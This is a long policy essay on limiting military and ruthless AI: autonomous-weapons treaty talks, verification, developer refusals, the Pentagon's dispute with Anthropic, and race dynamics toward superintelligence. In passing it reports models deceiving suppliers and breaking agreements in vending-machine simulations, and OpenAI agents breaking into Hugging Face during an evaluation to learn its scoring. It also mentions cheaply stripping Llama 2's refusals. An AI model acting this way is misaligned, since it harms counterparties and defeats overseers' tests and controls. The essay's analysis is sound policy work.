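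Governments then had to decide whether to turn the elements into law. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. It ended on 21 November with a decision to develop new rules by 2028, but the states did not decide whether those rules would be legally binding.

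Their statements in September show what several of them wanted:

| | Position | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | A binding protocol to the convention, negotiated quickly | Each country might otherwise interpret the law in its own way, and technology is moving too fast for more discussion |
| **United States** | Several more years of expert talks, with voluntary exchanges about national practice | Experts still disagree about how existing law applies, and about when to review modified weapons |
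| **Russia** | More discussion but no new restrictions, with each state choosing its own form of human control | Existing law is enough, and autonomous weapons could reduce harm |
| **India** | More time, and no obstacles to legitimate research | Countries face different threats |
| **Turkey** | A non-binding framework that never becomes the basis for a treaty | Human judgment does not require constant direct control |
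| **China** | A next step acceptable to everyone | None given in its short statement |

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published by The Science Diplomat in November, reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

Russia is right that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians. But Ukraine can't learn from that law whether a person checks the targets of Russian drones, and letting each state choose its own form of control makes this no easier to find out. Autonomous weapons could reduce harm, as Russia claims, if they fired only when they had identified a target with very high confidence, but nobody outside the army would know which threshold they used. ABC News offers a simpler explanation, that countries leading in AI weapons want fewer restrictions on developing them.

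The American objection has merit. A drone that passed a legal review in March may choose targets differently after an update in April, and the experts could not agree on when a changed weapon needs a new review. France also listed this problem as unfinished work. Austria answered that only negotiations with a clear aim, not more discussion, would settle such questions. After more than ten years of talks, Austria probably has the stronger argument, though a treaty that ignored updates would be easy to evade.

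The treaty's supporters worry about unpredictability as well as speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a January meeting at which some participants complained that the draft had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. Traceability also matters for verification, because without a record of how a weapon chose its target, even its owner may be unable to show that a person was in control.

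Some observers and former military officials want states to consider leaving the consensus process. Governments did so for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and both times produced a treaty within about two years. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these countries would do little to reduce their fear of one another, although it could make the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. South Africa and South Korea warned in September that separate negotiations would divide international efforts.

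### National rules and wider declarations

A state can also bind itself, as the US Department of Defense did with Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the revised text, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

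The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may prevent careless programmes by making named officials responsible for them. It does much less to reassure China, whose government can read the text but cannot see the reviews or learn how many waivers have been granted. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without anyone else's agreement. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the more basic problem that people still don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

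Three broader initiatives in November 2026 created no binding limits on military AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, by The Next Web, notes that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States and China did not sign. The British government plans a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, but it contains no commitments yet. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. He had earlier set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement on autonomous weapons, and he leaves office at the end of December.

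### What inspectors can count

Arms control has worked best for things that are large, slow to build and hard to hide. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched them destroy 2,692 missiles, and each country kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell them apart.

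Chemical weapons are harder to inspect, because a factory that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents as well. But inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have physical things to examine. They can weigh stocks, seal equipment and take samples, and some chemicals leave traces even after a plant has been cleaned. By July 2023, the convention's members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of the chemical weapons they had declared. Inspectors could still miss what a government hid. Syria, for example, continued to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

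Human control of a drone has no such physical form, since a software update is enough to remove the approval step.

| | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Human approval of drone strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors examine** | Missiles, launchers and factories | Stocks, equipment and chemical traces | Software and records |
| **Time needed to break the rule on a large scale** | Months or years | Weeks or months | Possibly minutes |
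| **Evidence of cheating** | Test flights, construction, movements | Residues and victims' injuries | Perhaps only a record that the owner controls |

The United States and China made a similar promise in 1998, when they agreed not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other, as the United States and Russia had done in 1994. Neither side could check the other's targeting computers, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The promises improved relations a little, but war planners could not sensibly rely on them.

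### Substitutes for counting

Inspectors could test the weapon itself, for example by jamming a drone's radio link and seeing whether it attacks a decoy lorry. A successful test shows only how that drone behaves with its current software. Inspectors could therefore take a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and later compare it with fingerprints taken from drones in service. Because inspectors would not need to read the program, this method might satisfy governments that refuse to share source code, such as Turkey's.

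Inspectors can often detect altered software by checking a small random sample of drones. If 5% of a large fleet carried altered software, checking 60 drones would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the inspectors would need access to a rival's front-line weapons and a way to ensure that drones did not report false software fingerprints. An army could also pass every inspection in peacetime, then update the whole fleet the night before an attack.

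Records of each strike would show more about how armies actually use military AI. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store what the operator saw and did in every attack, and give an international body a digital fingerprint of each record. An army could keep its tactics secret at first, but if it later altered a record, the record would no longer match its fingerprint. The country under attack would have its own list of strikes and could ask for the records of some of them.

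These approval records could prove that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person considered the target. An officer who approved every target at a glance would leave perfect records, and so might a program that pressed the button automatically. The records are also useless before a war, when there are no strikes to examine and fear of the rival's plans drives a race most strongly.

Investigators could instead wait for a suspicious incident. If drones keep finding new moving targets while heavy jamming cuts them off from their pilots, they are probably selecting targets without human approval. A single strike on a bus is much harder to interpret, because people also make such mistakes. Suppose 5% of an army's mistaken strikes come from drones that fired without approval, and investigators recognise 80% of these but wrongly blame autonomy for 10% of the other mistakes. Only about 30%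 of their accusations would be correct. If every accusation triggered retaliation, most of the retaliation would be for ordinary errors, and the agreement would probably collapse.

Limits on types of weapon or target require less knowledge of the software. The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people or behave unpredictably, and limiting others to certain targets, places and periods of time. An earlier version of the Geneva text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), included a ban on making, acquiring or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but let states keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Inspectors could count such a stock, but would first have to agree on which weapons belonged in it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

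A drone's physical features can help inspectors judge whether it could operate without a pilot. A drone that needs a fibre-optic cable to receive its pilot's commands cannot easily replace the pilot unless it carries enough computing power to recognise targets. Inspectors might also compare the number of drones with the number of people who control them. An army with 20 control stations could not properly approve 1,000 moving targets within ten minutes. A large mismatch would show that an army was preparing to fight without human approval, though not what any one drone does.

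Limits that are easier to check tend to forbid more ordinary weapons. A ban on all armed drones above a certain size would be fairly simple to monitor, but Ukraine and Russia would never accept it. A ban only on drones that choose human targets would leave armies most of what they want, but inspectors would have to find out how each drone chooses targets. The Geneva description faces the same trade-off. It covers any weapon capable of choosing targets, so a state can't exempt a weapon by claiming it has a different purpose, but a software update could give this capability to many drones with a camera and a modern processor.

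### A rule that failed and a ban that held

Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed on a rule that, like requiring human approval, made attackers slower and more vulnerable. Under a protocol signed in London in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea usually did not count as safe. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany accepted the rule.

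On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain apparently mistook it for an armed ship, and the German government denied responsibility. Over the following year, Germany abandoned the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning in one area after another. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked being destroyed. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

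The rule failed because obeying it could get a submarine's crew killed, while breaking it could cut off an island's food and fuel. Poor verification was not the cause, since everyone could see that ships were being sunk without warning. Retaliation did not restore the rule either, because each side used the other's violations to excuse its own. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

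A ban on blinding lasers has lasted much longer with almost no verification. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. China had recently offered one for export, and the United States cancelled a laser it was developing that year that could damage eyes. The treaty provides for no inspections, yet no army is known to have used such weapons widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined.

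Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and blinding soldiers offered few advantages over shooting them. The public also found deliberate blinding repulsive, and hardly any armies had bought the weapons yet. The ban has never been tested in a war between great powers, so it is hard to know whether states would keep to it if blinding lasers turned out to win battles.

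These two cases suggest that the temptation to cheat matters more than the ability to detect cheating. States broke the submarine rule even though violations were visible, but they have mostly kept the laser ban, which nobody checks. The 1987 missile treaty shows that good verification can preserve a limit for a long time even when states are more tempted to break it. But detection alone did not save the treaty, which ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

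Human control of nuclear decisions is a good candidate for an agreement without inspections, because leaders have strong reasons to keep that power themselves and a machine that launched missiles by mistake could destroy the country it was supposed to protect. A ban on small drones that hunt individual people might also last, if governments adopted it before armies depended on such weapons. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

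Requiring approval for every long-range drone strike looks more like the submarine rule. The requirement would hinder an army little in peacetime but a great deal under heavy jamming, so the pressure to abandon it would be greatest once a war had started. Before then, an agreement might still keep two states from building fully autonomous forces out of fear. It would be more durable if it limited the number of drones or the ways they could operate without a radio link, since an army would need months to reverse those limits.

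Even a well-established treaty can lose members when a threat grows. ThePrint notes that several European countries recently withdrew from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Russia had never joined the ban and kept its landmines, and once an invasion seemed possible, these countries wanted landmines again.

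## Limits set by AI developers and by AI law

Armies and trading firms rent or adapt many of their AI models from a few frontier developers. If all of those developers refused to support a particular use, many customers would have to do without it, even if their government had never signed a treaty. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each contract was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

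A limit built into a shared model can also reduce fear between competitors. If two hedge funds rent the same model and it refuses to place fake orders, neither has to worry that the other is using it to place them. The United States and China don't share suppliers, so an American developer's refusal restrains only the American side, which the Pentagon can see as holding back alone.

Some ruthless AI doesn't need a frontier model. The trading programs that learned to collude used simple reinforcement learning, and a drone's recognition software has to run on a small onboard computer. Limits set by AI developers matter most for work that needs a general model, such as analysing intelligence, proposing targets or running a business.

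### What a developer can do

A developer can forbid certain uses by contract, train its model to decline them, watch for breaches, and cut off customers who break the rules. A contract alone does little if the developer can't see what its customers do. A trained refusal works without monitoring, but the model responds only to what the user tells it. For example, an officer who wants to attack every vehicle in an area can ask the model to label vehicles in photographs and leave the attack to other software.

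Refusals also annoy honest customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 is ruthless, and a model refuses 90% of ruthless requests and 1% of legitimate ones. It will refuse about 11 of every 1,000 requests, and only about one in twelve of those refusals will be correct. Customers will mostly see the safeguard as a fault, which gives the developer a commercial reason to weaken it.

Monitoring often depends on outsiders. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon's servers instead.

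Developers have even less control on classified military networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic could do about misuse of Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security agencies:

| | Ordinary Claude customers | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
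| **Training** | The model declines some requests | A tailored version for government work |
| **Monitoring** | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see |
| **Cutting off access** | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot change or shut down a deployed model, only stop supplying new ones |

Anthropic's two bans therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. The company had the same problem as a state that signs an agreement on autonomous weapons with no way to verify compliance.

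### Obedience or values

Developers disagree about how far a model should follow its user. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest evidence of what they value.

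In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic aims to give its model, Claude, good values of its own. Claude should usually do what it is asked, but it may refuse as a conscientious objector, even when the request comes from Anthropic. It should not deceive the people who oversee it or resist being shut down. One of Anthropic's reasons for letting Claude refuse is that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have refused. If AI replaces those people, that check disappears unless the AI can refuse too.

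Anthropic's approach offers more protection in principle against a callous owner with an obedient AI, since the owner may ask for something harmful that no written boundary covers. OpenAI's approach is safer if training goes wrong, because a model that acts on mistaken values may be harder to correct than one that waits for instructions. There is also a democratic argument for OpenAI's approach, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide which of a government's lawful orders Claude should carry out. The two approaches overlap, though, because OpenAI sets boundaries that users can't remove and Anthropic gives human oversight priority over Claude's ethical judgment.

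Neither document has reliably stopped models from pursuing profit ruthlessly. In the vending-machine contests, models from both companies broke agreements with competitors and deceived suppliers. These simulations can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the rest of each model's training, but they show that publishing good values is much easier than training a model to keep them when its instructions reward something else.

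A large customer may also be able to order a version without the usual limits. Anthropic's constitution applied to its general models and allowed specialised ones to differ. The Pentagon seems to have wanted something similar from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that military records call for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates".

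OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the final contract did not include it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon now says that none of its current contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase. Whichever account is right, a military customer asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

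### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gradually relaxed its terms for them and by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

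Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

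The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its software. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, also feared that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. He said the company had suggested that officers could call it in real time to request an exception, which would be impractical in combat. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces some of the mistrust to an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

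On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was treating Claude as both a danger and essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

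The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later retreated from this, telling a court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

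Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the deal's limit on autonomous weapons relied largely on existing law and the Pentagon's directive, with the weaknesses described earlier. In an internal memo, Amodei called the promised safeguards "safety theater". Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic.

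### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A procurement law that began in 2010 | A broader supply chain law from 2018 |
| **What counts as a risk** | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Also a supplier changing what its product will do, even with good motives |
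| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Result** | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, by two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the day after the Pentagon finalised its decision, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. She thought this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was hostile. She also found that Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that it could not punish Anthropic for its public criticism.

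The appeals court answered the point about deployed models by saying that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides through training what each version will do. The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This reasoning is a serious problem for supplier limits because it lets the government treat trained refusals as a security risk, even though they are the safeguard that depends least on the customer's honesty.

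Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a week later, 17 former officials from both parties supported the company in a legal brief, which warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

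At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law still applied. Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A win would restore Anthropic's right to compete for contracts, but the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms.

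### Substitution and coercion

Refusal by AI developers has two weaknesses as a way to prevent ruthless AI, and the Pentagon has exploited both: the customer can find another supplier, or a state can make the refusal too expensive to sustain.

One willing supplier is enough to defeat a limit. If each of four developers independently had a 70% chance of refusing a use, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's claim that users liked the latest ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had a strong incentive to say this, but the replacements were evidently good enough, and the Pentagon kept using Claude while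 it switched, so Anthropic's refusal probably denied it very little.

The dispute led Michael to conclude that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model and should have several. That is sensible for any buyer, since the best model changes often, but it will leave any supplier that objects in future with less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

Coercion raised the potential cost to Anthropic of refusing. Its contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which a large developer can afford to lose. According to evidence that the government did not dispute in the California case, the full set of measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic still refused, so a state can't always force compliance this way, but a smaller company with more defence customers might have given in.

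The government's hostility to Anthropic also had limits. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies were seeking access to the company's newer model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. A developer with a capability that nobody else can supply is partly protected from being replaced or coerced. But the protection lasts only while the developer is ahead, which gives even a scrupulous one a reason to race.

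A developer's refusal may still be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the customer. The dispute made the Pentagon's demands public, produced court records that outsiders can read, and forced OpenAI to explain its terms. But it gave China no assurance about American weapons, because the Pentagon's replacement models run on classified networks where even their developers may see little.

### Models without a supplier

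An army or a fund can avoid suppliers by training its own model. Few customers have the computing power and researchers to train a general model close to the frontier. Narrow systems cost far less, and trading firms have built their own for decades.

States and firms can avoid developers' limits more easily by using open-weight models. The best are some months behind the leading closed models, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it even if its developer objects. Licences don't do much to prevent forbidden uses. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, although the licence forbade this. Users who can alter a model can also easily undo its training to refuse requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

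An AI developer's limits on its models work only if a customer would lose more by switching to a weaker open-weight model than it would gain from being ruthless. Suppose a fund could earn 5% more with an agent that deceives other traders. If the best open-weight model earns 8% less than the best closed one, the fund is better off with the closed model and its limits. If the gap is 3%, the fund does better by switching. The gap matters most in work where small differences in ability decide who wins, and hardly at all in simple tasks such as writing thousands of misleading messages.

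### Promises to slow down

Developers could also agree among themselves to hold back, or promise to do so if others did. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax some of its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

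Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

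Under that condition, if two developers make the same promise and each believes the other is slightly ahead, neither has to slow down. The race models give Anthropic's argument mixed support. In the Chicago model, dropping a credible commitment to go slowly makes competitors speed up too. But a promise that competitors already expected Anthropic to break would not have influenced them.

In September Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. This suggests that the leaders see the race at least partly as a trust game, in which each would slow down if the others did. But these statements don't bind the companies, and a company that intended to keep racing would also have reason to voice support, since it would benefit if its rivals slowed down.

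In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed a joint statement. This is probably the open letter Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Employees can pressure a developer in ways governments can't easily match, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. But those who leave for a rival only move the work there, which may be why employees also appealed to government.

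Public criticism of Anthropic grew in November. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped commitments. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some people who want AI to develop faster.

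The strongest part of this criticism is that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the developer. Anthropic's February reasoning is the obvious defence, and it should carry some weight with critics who think the other leading developers are less careful. The statement could also backfire. If a developer that withdrew a promise is criticised more than one that never made it, other developers will learn to promise less.

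### When slowing down is illegal

Competition law makes it risky for competing firms to agree on restraint. The US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is a poor defence. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low-priced work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the society could not override that decision.

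Agreements about technology can break the law even when nobody fixes a price. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. In 2021 the European Union fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers would differ from these carmakers in holding back technology that might endanger people rather than protect them. Regulators would still have good reason to check an agreement to release new models more slowly, because it could also keep prices high and protect the leading developers from newcomers. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh worry that even government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

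A joint refusal to supply an army could also count as an illegal boycott. Developers face less legal risk if each decides separately. The law mostly does not cover the trading programs that keep profits high by reacting to each other, because they have no agreement. For the same reason, two developers could probably match each other's pace lawfully if each watched the other's progress and made its own decisions. They would need enough public information to do this, which is one more reason to require developers to disclose their internal systems.

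Governments can remove the legal risk for AI developers that agree to slow down. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and European law exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The main obstacle is therefore political, since the government would have to want the developers to slow down.

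### What the EU's AI law covers

A law can bind every developer that sells in its market, so careful developers don't lose customers to careless ones by complying. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest such law, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers military drones and models adapted only for an army. The act would apply if a police force or a bank later used one of these systems.

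The act applies more directly to finance. Its high-risk category, which carries duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. The act also bans AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that cause significant harm, so the ban could cover an agent that tricks small investors out of their savings.

Developers of the most powerful general models underlying AI systems have separate duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply to a model sold to the public even if an army also uses it. They could make the ordinary version of a model safer, but they don't stop its developer from building a less restrained military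 version.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes it illegal for them to secretly break their own promises. They can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

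### Liability and the suit against OpenAI

Because liability applies only after harm occurs, legislators don't have to predict every dangerous use. Liability could also support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A developer that had to pay for damage to others would have more to lose from pulling ahead of safety research.

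California is testing in court how far existing law limits AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit's central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

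OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case concerns ruthlessness that came from the AI and the way OpenAI ran it, rather than from a callous owner. If California wins, testing powerful agents without secure barriers will become more expensive for developers, and a careful developer will be at less of a disadvantage for spending time on those barriers. If California loses, that would suggest a developer can avoid responsibility by pointing out that nobody intended the harm. The courts may take years to decide, and developers will release many more models in the meantime.

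Liability deters less well as disasters get larger. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can spend $10 billion to remove a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society. But the developer can lose at most the $500 billion it owns, so the precaution saves it only $5 billion in expected losses, and it has no financial reason to spend the $10 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they still can. The Hugging Face attack might be such an incident, depending on what the court finds.

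Military use also largely escapes liability. Governments are often immune from lawsuits over combat, and American courts protect contractors that follow precise government specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. A developer that supplied a less restrained model at the Pentagon's request might therefore face less legal risk than one that sold the same model to a hedge fund.

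## Halting, deterring or outrunning rival superintelligence projects

A country that loses the race to superintelligence may never catch up, whereas an army with worse drones this year can build better ones next year, and a fund that loses money can earn it back. According to Katzke and Futerman, the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others only if its military power leapt ahead, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and if it could prevent nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might prevent retaliation by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that nothing gets through.

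The leap could come from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether a small lead would then be enough. An AI might defeat a rival 15 levels of capability behind it but not one a single level behind, and a follower can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or training on its answers. Nobody knows which view is right, but a government will feel the pressure as long as it believes lasting dominance is possible.

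That belief makes even a modest precaution hard to justify. Suppose two states are racing, each with a 50% chance of winning, and one considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If it wins, there is a 15% chance that its system will get out of control, so its chance of winning safely is 42.5%. A safety test would delay its project enough to lower its chance of winning to 48%. By the state's reckoning, the test is worthwhile only if it reduces the 15% risk to below about 11.5%, so a test that reduced the risk to 12% would look like a mistake.

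Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the first atomic test, which took place after Germany had surrendered. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials who expected to lose an AI race would accept a risk above 10%.

Governments could try to stop every superintelligence project, threaten to sabotage any that gets too close to succeeding, or build superintelligence first with enough of a lead to be careful.

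| | How it could reduce the incentive to cut safety | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Nobody can win, so nobody has to hurry | Each side can see that the other has stopped |
| **Deter** | Rivals disable any project that sprints ahead | Each side can find and disable the other's projects, and both know it |
| **Outrun** | The leader has time to spare for safety | A long lead, and a leader that spends it on safety |

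### Proposals for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

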